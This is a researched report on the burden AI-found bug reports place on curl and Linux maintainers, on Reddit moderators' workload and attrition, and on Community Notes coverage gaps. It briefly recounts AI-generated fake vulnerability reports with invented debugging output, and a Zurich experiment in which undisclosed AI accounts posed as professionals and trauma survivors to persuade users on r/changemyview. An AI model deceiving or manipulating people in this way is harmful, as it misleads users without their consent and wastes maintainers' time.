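Anthropic is developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026). A shared scale helps companies agree on how serious a flaw is, but hunters still have to report it to each company separately, and each company decides for itself whether to pay. Anthropic lets hunters tell other companies about similar flaws, and Microsoft directs anyone who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model to OpenAI.

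## What do AI-found bugs cost the volunteers who must fix them?

Anyone with an AI tool can now produce a report of a software flaw in minutes. The open-source maintainers who receive it, often unpaid, may then need hours or days to check it, whether it turns out to be real or false.

### From report to fix

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its developers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, founded the project and still leads it. His *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how the security team handles a report.

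Someone replies within an hour on average. Several members then try to establish whether the fault exists and whether an attacker could use it. If it exists but an attacker couldn't use it, it goes on the public bug list as an ordinary bug. If an attacker could use it, it is a vulnerability, and the team agrees on its severity with the reporter and writes a patch. The team also writes an advisory listing the affected versions and the exact changes that introduced and fixed the flaw. It assigns the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that security staff use to track it, and warns the makers of operating systems about a week before publication.

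Most of the effort comes before anyone writes a fix. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October 2026 talk, Stenberg estimates that this work takes "hours to days per issue" and adds that the fix itself is usually quick. Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security software and may not be neutral, but even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

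### Who pays curl's developers

The curl security team had six members in October 2026, including Stenberg. *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026) calls membership a volunteer role "without monetary compensation", but Stenberg has worked on curl full time since 2019, and he and a few others earn money from companies that buy support contracts.

Those customers are a small minority of the companies that use curl. Apple has shipped curl with every version of its desktop operating system since 2001, but Stenberg says the company has never sponsored the project or bought support. The security team's work benefits billions of people through companies that mostly pay nothing for it.

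Stenberg has remarked that the median open-source project has one maintainer, who often does the work as a hobby (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026).

### The flood of false reports

curl ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or at least $1,150 each on average. For several years, more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to Stenberg.

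When 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, the team had to read about seven reports to find one. When the share was below 5%, it had to read more than 20. If a false report takes two hours to dismiss, the wasted work per vulnerability rises from about 12 hours to at least 38.

Two hours may be too low an estimate for the more convincing fake reports. In May 2025 someone reported an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent web protocol. The report traced the flaw to a function that didn't exist and included output from an invented debugging session. Stenberg said at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that he had wasted "far too much time" on it. In one week of December 2025, the project received 12 reports through HackerOne and confirmed none. Stenberg complained in his weekly email of 20 December that he seemed to have done nothing but deal with reports.

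Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. Banning them didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, which he hoped would remove the incentive to make them up.

The evidence that bounties caused the problem is mixed. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that reports to those projects had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Someone in the FOSDEM audience described a 600% increase at a project that had never offered a bounty. Reports to curl dropped substantially after the payments ended, but the project had also changed where people had to send them, so the two effects are hard to separate. Curl returned to HackerOne in March but did not resume paying bounties.

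### When the reports became good

The short respite ended around March 2026, when curl began receiving large numbers of detailed and mostly accurate reports. By late May, more than one was arriving each day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Invented reports had almost disappeared. Reporters were still using AI, but the tools had become much better at finding real faults and writing a "reproducer", a small program that triggers the fault.

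By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as in the almost seven years of its bug bounty. Finding them was good for curl's users, because the flaws were already in the code and criminals could have used similar tools to discover them.

Valid reports were in some ways worse for the maintainers than false ones, because a real vulnerability has to go through every step up to publication. In *The pressure*, from May 2026, Stenberg writes that he normally works about 50 hours a week but was working more than ever and spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He also worried about his teammates, and thought he might soon have to cut back.

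Reports also arrived at an unpredictable pace. On one public holiday in May, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months of 2024. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day. At two hours each, ten reports would take 20 hours to assess, or more than three hours a day from each of the six members, before anyone wrote a patch or an advisory.

Some of Stenberg's readers have told him to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he answers that this would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. The support contracts also oblige him and some colleagues to provide secure releases.

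Deciding that a bug is not a vulnerability can also take work. After curl made one such decision, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked the project for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before ruling in the project's favour. The bug affected only web addresses that began with a stray dot, which almost nobody uses.

Many AI-found flaws are similarly unlikely to be exploited, but the curl team can't safely skim the reports. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner, the company's new AI service for checking open-source code, to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team rated it "high" rather than "critical" because the attack needed a rare combination of conditions. It was still one of the project's worst flaws in years, and the team moved its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

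### A month off, then open doors

curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except that companies with support contracts still got their usual service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, said that anyone with an emergency could buy a contract or wait until August. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work they had neglected, such as reviewing new features.

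No company bought a contract because of the break. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected existing customers to keep paying for fixes that everyone would eventually get. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the month's delay, though he thought it unlikely.

By October the key maintainers were "strained, overloaded" again, as Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). From 26 October, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, where anyone could help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, but he accepted the risk because these flaws do limited damage and he saw no other way to spread the work.

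The change brought in volunteers who picked up public reports and proposed fixes, many written partly with AI, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 21 November 2026. More than 200 people had contributed code that year, a record. All of it still needed review, and Stenberg was spending more of his own time on that. The project had already limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, after a rise in AI-assisted changes that some senders didn't seem to understand.

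Reports slowed to eight that week, none of them a vulnerability. But two weeks later curl had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner, which the team put aside until after its next release.

### The Internet Bug Bounty pause

On 27 March 2026, HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded scheme it runs that had paid curl's rewards for several years. On the scheme's policy page, HackerOne calls this a pause and says AI has shifted the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. curl had ended its own bounty two months earlier because too few reports were real, whereas HackerOne was worried about getting more genuine findings than maintainers could handle.

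The scheme gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. On a $500 reward, the people who had checked the report, patched the code and written the advisory would have shared $100. Projects lose even that share while the scheme is paused, although HackerOne is still processing earlier submissions and giving qualifying projects free use of its platform, including AI tools for triage.

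Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, paused its bug bounty program as a result. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer-driven project has no budget to pay rewards itself. Finders are no longer paid, but the project still accepts reports and promises the same response times, so volunteers must still handle them.

### Is curl typical?

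In 2025 the problem probably wasn't widespread, given HackerOne's comparison with Ruby, Node and Rails. By October 2026 it looked much more so. Stenberg's slides list 28 projects with too many security reports, including Python, Django, Firefox and Ruby. The list doesn't show how bad the problem is in each project, and some of the projects, such as Firefox, have paid staff.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has had a similar experience, though companies employ many of its developers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who were "completely overwhelmed". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, was calmer in a talk in August. According to Samuel (2026), in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, he attributes the surge to decades of underinvestment and expects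 about 18 busy months. Kroah-Hartman said that a quarter to a third of even the best models' findings are false, and that kernel developers filter these out by asking for a fix along with the report.

The kernel project has also stopped handling AI-found bugs in secret, because AI tools find the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*).

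Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, suggested in November that the flood of AI-prompted patches to Linux may have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). One part of the kernel has had more AI-written fixes than bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. If that spreads, maintainers will have fewer fixes to write but still many to review.

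It isn't clear that the volume of AI-found bugs has made many people quit. One member left curl's security team in October 2026, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, will stop in April 2027. Stenberg mentioned both departures in his weekly email of 16 October 2026 but gave no reason for either.

### What AI companies give in return

The help that Stenberg describes from AI companies is mostly scans, reports and draft patches rather than money.

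| Date in 2026 | Source | What curl received | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic | One scan with its Mythos model | 1 vulnerability out of 5 claimed, plus about 20 ordinary bugs |
| June | Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI | A week of a security engineer's time | 1 confirmed vulnerability among 22 issues, as of 12 June |
| September | Aisle, an AI security company | 160 reports of ordinary bugs, many with patches | Mostly genuine |
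| November | Anthropic | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with patches | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 findings that were neither |

Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its Mythos model through the Linux Foundation, an industry body, and Stenberg signed a contract for it. After weeks of delay, he accepted an offer to have someone else run the scan. The team then needed several hours to narrow the report's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities to one. Stenberg found the report useful but thought the publicity around Mythos was mostly marketing.

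curl's maintainers asked to join OSS Scanner, so the 45 findings in November weren't unsolicited. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, judged them to be good reports that were far too eager to call bugs vulnerabilities. About 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the other reports that year. Some of the patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. Two weeks after the findings arrived, 11 of the bugs still needed attention. Stenberg wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, curl might reconsider taking part.

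Stenberg is much more positive about Aisle, whose engineers found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over about a year and stayed to help with repairs. One of them, Joshua Rogers, was the fourth most frequent contributor of code to curl in 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 25 September 2026. This is good advertising for Aisle, but the company also does some of the work that its reports create.

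Above all, Stenberg wants more companies that use curl to pay for support so that the project can hire more developers. He wrote in May that he had "no illusions" this would happen.

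## How much do volunteer moderators do, and why do they leave?

Reddit's volunteer moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, which would have cost about $3.4 million a year at American rates for paid moderation. The real total is higher because the available records leave out much of the work. Moderators who quit tend to blame lack of time and conflicts with other moderators more than abusive users or disturbing posts.

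### What the logs record

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) bases its estimate on "mod logs", which list the actions moderators take with Reddit's built-in tools. Normally only a forum's moderators can see its log. The researchers used 84 logs that forums had chosen to publish, and asked the moderators of 400 randomly chosen forums for access to theirs. Only 36 forums agreed, and some of their moderators also shared logs from six other forums they ran. The 126 logs covered more than 900 human moderators and 800,000 of their actions.

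A log shows when a moderator finished an action but not when they started it. The researchers therefore counted the time since the moderator's previous action as working time if it was no longer than 60 seconds. For longer gaps, they used the moderator's median time for that type of task. A moderator who read an argument for ten minutes before removing one comment would be credited with less than a minute of work.

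To extend the result to the whole site, the team modelled the working time of 378 active moderators from public signs of activity, such as how often they posted comments with an official moderator badge. They then applied the model to all 21,522 active moderators they could identify and estimated their combined work at 466 hours a day. A check with a different method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours.

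The average of 78 seconds per moderator per day is misleading because a few people do most of the work. In the sample, the busiest 10% did 68% of the work and spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day on it, while the median moderator spent 10 seconds. A forum could probably lose the least active half of its listed moderators without much trouble, but losing even one of the busiest could cause serious difficulty.

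The same team's second paper, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022), found that bots took 73% of the roughly 25,800 moderation actions a day in the 126 forums. Alipour and colleagues' figure of 44% is lower, but they counted only approvals and removals, and in a different set of forums. Human moderators removed about 2,300 posts and comments a day and approved nearly as many. Approvals are practically invisible to ordinary members, because an approved comment looks like any other. Removing comments, the task outsiders notice most, can make up as little as 2% of the human work.

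### From hours to dollars

At 466 hours a day, the work comes to 170,090 hours a year, or about 85 full-time jobs of 2,000 hours each. To estimate a wage, Li and colleagues looked up what paid moderators charge on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The median for the 31 they found in the United States was $20 an hour. At that rate, a year of the work was worth $3.4 million, or about 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue of $120 million.

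The result depends heavily on the wage.

| Hourly rate | Value of 170,090 hours |
|---|---|
| $6 (median for Upwork moderators in the Philippines) | $1.0 million |
| $7.25 (US federal minimum wage) | $1.2 million |
| $15 (a minimum wage that campaigners have sought) | $2.6 million |
| $20 (median for Upwork moderators in the US) | $3.4 million |
| $26 (mean for Upwork moderators in the US) | $4.4 million |

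The number of hours is a minimum because the logs don't record the time moderators spend answering messages from users, discussing difficult cases on Discord or Slack, or writing bots. The estimate also excludes private forums, and the 60-second rule removes most of the time spent on slow decisions. Li and colleagues add that Upwork's rates may be too low, because a dominant marketplace can push wages down.

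The highest estimate of the work's value, $3 billion a year, is harder to believe as a measure of moderators' time. At $20 an hour, that value would require about 411,000 hours a day, or nearly seven hours from each of the 60,000 moderators active daily in late 2023.

None of these figures measures what Reddit would pay to replace its volunteers. Paid staff would need managers and would have to learn the customs of thousands of forums, and Li and colleagues doubt that the company could fully replace the volunteers. The percentage of revenue is also out of date. Reddit's revenue reached $2.2 billion in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Reddit Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), so the value of the 2020 hours would now be about 0.15% of revenue. Moderators presumably work more hours now, but surely not eighteen times as many.

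### What AI has added to the work

The logs date from 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT. Since then, many moderators have also had to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a post. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 Reddit moderators that summer, all from forums that restricted AI-generated content. Only 4% of the forums they checked had a rule about AI, but among the largest 1% of forums, the share was 20%.

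The moderators described a slow process for identifying AI-generated posts. They looked for telltale phrases, checked the account's age and history, and compared the post with the user's earlier writing. Six also pasted posts into detection software, although they knew it was unreliable, and one complained that a detector had flagged every poem as AI. Some then talked to the user or watched the account for a while, because a false accusation can drive away a genuine member. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where volunteers answer history questions at length, called the process "a lot of extra work". Moderators have to read all of a long answer even if someone produced it in seconds.

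Eight of the 15 moderators were worried about malicious uses of AI. Some automated accounts post harmless AI-written comments to build a reputation score that gets them around limits on new accounts. Bots running ChatGPT also attacked r/AskHistorians, and its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff for help. But only three of the 15 spoke of a heavier workload, and a moderator of r/CryptoCurrency thought the problem had calmed down since early 2023. Because the researchers sought out forums with restrictions on AI, moderators elsewhere may have been even less concerned.

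Detectors provide little evidence that a large share of Reddit posts are AI-generated. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that 2.5% of 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated. The share was probably higher in the later months, since ChatGPT came out almost a year into that period. However, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts from 2024–25 got almost the same detector scores as posts from 2021–22.

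The detectors were much less reliable for comments. Given one human comment and one by the older model GPT-4o, a detector called Binoculars would give the AI comment the more suspicious score 94% of the time. For GLM-5.2, the figure was only 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. AI comments could therefore have become much more common without showing up in these scores.

AI posts can create a lot of work for moderators even when they are rare. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts, 25 of them by AI, and uses a detector that catches 80% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A moderator would have to check 69 flagged posts, of which 20 would be by AI and 49, or about seven in ten, would be by humans.

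On Reddit's r/RealOrAI, members post images, videos and audio clips and decide together whether each one is real, while a bot tallies their opinions. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) counted 7,945 posts there, 92% of them since the bot was introduced in May 2025. The forum bans AI-generated text in comments, so its moderators also have to look for that.

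### The experiment on r/changemyview

Two of the people Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 moderated r/changemyview, a forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Neither was very concerned about AI. One expected it to make trolling easier but didn't think the moderators would be "too stressed" by it.

In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich told the forum's moderators that they had been running undisclosed AI accounts there to test how persuasive the accounts were. The moderators had not discovered the experiment themselves. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the accounts' comments, the accounts posed as professionals and as people with traumatic experiences, and tailored arguments to individual users. The experiment broke the forum's rule against undisclosed automation, and the researchers had not asked users for consent. It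 ended after moderators, users and Reddit's administrators objected.

The moderators then had to explain to members what had happened and complain to the university, neither of which would appear in a mod log. Such work is probably rare, but it takes far more effort than removing spam. Members also had a new reason to suspect one another. A moderator of a political forum had already told Lloyd and colleagues that users were accusing each other of posting AI comments, which moderators then had to treat as incivility.

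### Why moderators quit

In 2022, Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues published a survey about why people had stopped moderating Facebook groups and Reddit forums, and several recent papers rely on it. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that the two main reasons were having too little time and struggling with other moderators in the group. Taposhi and colleagues put more weight on the second, writing that moderators leave mainly because of conflict with each other rather than abusive users.

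The survey's findings suggest that volunteers face different problems from paid moderators. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of burnout among Wikipedia's administrators, contrasts volunteers, who often quit over conflict, burnout and unsupportive leaders, with commercial moderators, for whom traumatic content is a bigger problem. A contractor may spend every shift on the worst material a platform receives, whereas many volunteers mostly deal with spam and arguments. Volunteers can also leave a distressing forum more easily than a contractor can leave a job.

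Moderators who cite "too little time" may have other reasons for leaving, because it is a polite explanation and people can usually find time for something they enjoy. But it also fits the logs, in which a few people do most of the work. Many moderators prefer to share the work with a team. Taposhi and colleagues cite research showing that Facebook moderators share the emotional burden too. A moderator who quarrels with teammates can therefore lose both practical help and the people they would normally complain to.

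Alipour and colleagues found that in about one in seven of the cases in their logs, two or more moderators, human or automated, had made contradictory decisions. When one human overruled another, the one who overruled had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Most of these reversals are probably routine, but a newcomer whose decisions keep getting reversed could easily lose interest.

Moderators also commonly face abuse from users, even if it isn't the main reason they give for leaving. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* cites research by J. Nathan Matias in which Reddit moderators often received complaints containing racist slurs and threats of violence. When nobody replaces a moderator who leaves, the forum may get worse, and some moderators close their forum instead of handing it over.

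Better tools could reduce the workload and some of the friction. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 Reddit forums about the queue where Reddit collects reported posts. Most used it, but they regularly had to leave it to read the surrounding conversation or check a user's history. They also had trouble coordinating with teammates working through the same reports. Many relied on add-ons by outside developers, or on an old version of the site that Reddit had stopped updating. The survey didn't cover why people quit, so it can't show how many would stay if the tools improved.

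Pay alone probably wouldn't prevent burnout. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), based on interviews with people in the industry, describes high burnout and turnover among paid moderators and the company employees who work on the same problems. One interviewee said that moderators "don't feel they have a voice", even though they see new trends first. According to the paper, this gap is even wider for volunteers, who are not on the staff.

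### How long note writers stay

Departures from Community Notes can be measured directly from its public data. In 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month, according to a 2025 article in Indicator by Alexios Mantzarlis. New writers were joining quickly but staying for less time. Of those who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63% were still writing six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

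Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found a similar decline in retention over a full year, from 46% of writers who started in early 2023 to 34% of those who started in early 2024. Part of the decline may reflect a change in who joined, since X opened the programme to many more countries during this period and the earliest volunteers may have been unusually keen. The figures cover only writing, so volunteers who stopped writing notes but still rated them count as having left.

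Losing a prolific writer can matter much more than losing a casual one. In 2024, the top 1% of writers wrote 32% of the notes that raters found helpful, and the top 7.5% wrote half. The programme could therefore shrink if a few hundred prolific writers lost interest, even if it replaced every casual writer who left.

### Does seeing a note published keep people writing?

Most notes never appear, which may discourage volunteers and explain the decline. But the writers of hidden notes may also have been less committed from the start. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing volunteers whose first notes scored just above and just below the display threshold, a helpfulness score of 0.4. A note that scores 0.41 is probably about as good as one that scores 0.39, but normally only the higher-scoring one appears. If the volunteers with the higher-scoring notes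 go on to write more often, publication is the likely reason.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, compared about 6,000 first notes within 0.05 of the threshold. It reported that publication raised the chance of writing another note by "5%", and Indicator repeated the figure. The increase was actually 5.2 percentage points, because the analysis measured the difference in the share of authors who wrote again. If about 69% would have written again anyway, that is a relative increase of about 7.5%.

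A revised version from 2026 no longer supports a firm conclusion. X keeps a visible note up until its score falls to 0.39, and scores change as ratings arrive. As a result, 78% of notes with final scores between 0.39 and 0.40 had been visible at some point. Many of the writers counted as near misses in the first version had seen their notes published.

The team corrected for this by excluding notes within 0.01 of the threshold and accounting for whether each note had ever appeared. The estimated effect rose to 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.3 to +23.5, so publication might have a large effect on new writers or none. The test also covers only a volunteer's first note, and someone who keeps writing after one hidden note may still quit after twenty.

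In May 2025, a fault briefly stopped notes from appearing anywhere on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Those who carried on may not have noticed the fault. Other changes could also be driving writers away, including X's introduction of AI note writers and its chatbot Grok.

### The Reddit protest of 2023

When one volunteer leaves, others can usually fill the gap, so individual departures rarely show how much a company needs its volunteers. In 2023, moderators at two companies collectively stopped work.

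Reddit's dispute began in April, when the company announced it would charge for heavy use of its API, which outside software uses to read the site and post to it. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) explains that Reddit wanted to stop other companies from using its data to train AI models for free. But the price, $0.24 per 1,000 requests, also applied to independent phone apps. The most popular, Apollo, had about 900,000 daily users. If each user generated 100 requests a day, its developer would have owed almost $8 million a year. Moderators feared losing both the apps and the outside tools they worked with.

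Almost 7,000 Reddit forums, including r/funny, r/gaming and r/science, went private on 12 June, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment that was running on Reddit at the time. They made up about 2% of the 337,399 forums that Lloyd and colleagues catalogued that summer, but included some of the biggest. The closures briefly crashed the site and continued on and off through June.

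Reddit exempted moderation tools and some accessibility apps from the charges but otherwise kept its prices, and Apollo shut down. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* recounts that Reddit also replaced some of the protesting moderators. The replacements were also volunteers. In 2024, Reddit began requiring moderators to get its approval before making a public forum private, which makes another protest of this kind much harder. Reddit's revenue grew by 69% in 2025, so any commercial damage didn't last.

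The protest is a weaker test of Reddit's dependence on volunteer moderators than it seems, because a closed forum doesn't need moderating. It showed that volunteers could block access to some of the pages where Reddit sells advertising, but not what those pages would look like if they stayed open without moderators. Reddit's response suggests that it can do without particular moderators as long as enough other people want the role.

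### The Stack Exchange strike

Moderators went on strike at Stack Exchange, a company that runs a network of question-and-answer sites. Its largest site is Stack Overflow, which is for programmers. After ChatGPT appeared, several of the sites banned AI-generated answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) found that the bans made such answers significantly less common but didn't eliminate them, partly because moderators couldn't identify them all.

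At the end of May 2023, the company told moderators that, in most cases, they could no longer remove answers merely because they suspected AI had written them. It was worried about false accusations, and the worry had some basis, since Lloyd and colleagues cite evidence that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language. Many moderators thought the order would let plausible but wrong answers fill the sites. In June they went on strike and refused to handle users' reports, and volunteers switched off the software they ran to catch spam. The sites stayed online, but the remaining moderators and the company's staff had to do the strikers' work.

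The strike ended in August with a settlement that let moderators resume removing AI answers if they found agreed signs of machine writing. Stack Exchange may have given way where Reddit didn't because the concession cost it little money, whereas Reddit would have had to give up a new source of income. Stack Exchange's product also depended on correct answers, and its experienced moderators would have been hard to replace quickly. It is less clear that the moderators were right about the bans, since Lloyd and colleagues cite a study which found that banning AI reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers on the network.

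## Which harms do volunteers miss?

Volunteers tend to miss false claims that divide people politically, and they see almost none of people's private conversations with chatbots. It is hard to establish how much harm they miss overall because nobody has a count of all the harm to compare with platforms' records of volunteer activity.

### Why counting notes is not enough

Coverage is the share of harms that volunteers find and act on. Counting their actions isn't enough to measure it, because coverage also depends on the total number of harms. If volunteers correct 1,000 of 2,000 false posts one year and 1,500 of 10,000 the next, they have made 50% more corrections, but coverage has fallen from 50% to 15%.

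In September 2026, Meta said that the daily volume of Community Notes in the United States was double that of the professional fact-checks it had ended. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, instead measured what share of a set of false posts carried a note. Of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of AFP, a news agency, had fact-checked since April 2025, 3.0% carried one, compared with 20.5% on X.

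Both Meta's claim and the 3.0% can be true, because volunteers mostly choose different posts from the fact-checkers. Meta publishes about 240 notes a day, so its claim implies that the fact-checkers labelled roughly 120 posts a day. Volunteers could write all 240 notes about faked animal videos and celebrity rumours without covering any post on AFP's list. The posts they missed included ones that misled people about a childhood vaccine, promoted nicotine pouches as good for health or alleged fraud in New York's mayoral election.

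AFP's list is a harsh test, though, because AFP itself would score 100% by definition, and volunteers may have corrected some posts that professionals would never have reached. Meta also told Mantzarlis that its programme is newer than X's and needs time, which is fair, since the list goes back to the month the programme launched. The comparison with X is more informative because the same agency chose both sets of posts.

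*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis's review of the month before the November 2026 midterms, draws on 6,519 notes he collected from a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. About a quarter, 1,669, concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to forbid fact-checkers from flagging, so volunteers reach some falsehoods that the old programme couldn't. But many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context, so the count overstates how many corrections users saw. The feed also left out notes that never appeared.

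Other researchers have listed posts on X that seemed to need a correction. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), written for ISD, a group that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled widely seen false posts about two news events. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) followed a single rumour. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at posts for which at least five users had requested a note.

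| Posts | Who chose them | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram posts fact-checked since April 2025 | AFP | 3.0% |
| X posts fact-checked since April 2025 | AFP | 20.5% |
| X posts with at least five requests for a note | X's users | 17.1% |
| 50 false X posts about two hurricanes in 2024 | ISD | 10% |
| 50 false X posts about the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 | ISD | Just over 20% |
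| 29 X posts with a false vote count in June 2026 | DiResta | None |

None of these is a random sample of falsehoods, and DiResta chose her case because the notes had failed. Still, people with different ideas of what needs correcting all found that no more than about one post in five got a visible note. Such a list would be harder to draw up for fan reports or bug bounties, because victims without fans may generate few reports and companies reject reports of flaws outside a bounty's scope.

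### Notes that arrive after the audience

The 50 hurricane posts together had more than 111 million views. Only five carried a note, typically added about 46 hours after the post. That figure is rough because it is based on five notes, but even half that delay would be too long. Chuai and colleagues found that such posts get half of their early reposts in about six hours. Some of the rumours encouraged people to reject help from relief agencies, and a correction two days later is of little use to someone who has already refused help.

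Of the 45 posts without a visible note, half had at least one proposed note with too few favourable ratings to be shown, and the other half had no proposed notes. After the attempt on Trump's life, the main problem was that too few volunteers were writing notes, since fewer than 15% of the uncorrected posts had a proposed note.

X's data as a whole also suggest that much of the delay comes before anyone writes a note. In early 2025, half of the notes that appeared did so within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being submitted, but the median delay from the original post was over 15 hours. Subtracting one median from another gives a rough estimate, but instant rating would probably remove only about a third of the wait. Reducing the rest would depend on volunteers finding posts sooner.

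### Claims that divide people

Notes on contested subjects are at a disadvantage because a note needs approval from both political camps. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's analysis of 1.9 million notes, election-related notes did worse than notes in general in all four elections they examined.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
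| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the three European countries, election notes were about a quarter less likely to appear than notes in general. In the United States they were less than half as likely, so the gap seems to depend on how divided the raters are.

Prominent political accounts also escape correction more often. Only 3% of Elon Musk's posts with a proposed note showed one, and for Kamala Harris's campaign account the share was below 0.1%. These figures would be less worrying if many of the proposed notes were bad ones, which partisans may write about politicians they dislike. But ISD's analysts judged 11 of the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 US elections to be accurate and necessary, and only two appeared.

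The Los Angeles rumour is the clearest example of accurate notes failing. After the mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The Associated Press's automated feed had added the votes for one group of candidates 60 seconds before those for Pratt's group, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The county had published the figures, and the US Attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, called the claim false.

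Volunteers and automated accounts proposed 60 notes on 29 posts, which had about 25 million views. DiResta counted 51 notes that debunked the claim, none of which appeared. They had plenty of ratings, so the usual explanation, that too few people voted, doesn't apply. DiResta concludes that a faction strongly motivated to believe a lie can in effect veto a basic fact-check. She adds that the system works very well on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, which no political camp feels obliged to defend.

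In ISD's topic analysis, the notes that appeared on conspiracy theories mostly dealt with fringe beliefs, such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing. Claims that the 2020 US election was stolen were more common and mattered more politically, but were less likely to get a note.

The main defence of requiring agreement is that it earns trust. De la Fuente and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum seem to trust Community Notes, including some whose own posts had received one. They suggest that this trust could fall if notes appeared more often on contested subjects. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* also describes research in which readers of all political leanings found notes more trustworthy than plain warning labels.

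That research compared a note that explained the error with a label that didn't, and ISD says the added context was the key reason people trusted the note. A clear explanation from a professional might have earned as much trust. The defence is more persuasive when applied to people who have already taken sides, since many of them dismissed the labels platforms used in 2020 as biased. But some of the 25 million views of the Los Angeles posts must have come from people with no firm opinion, and they saw no correction either.

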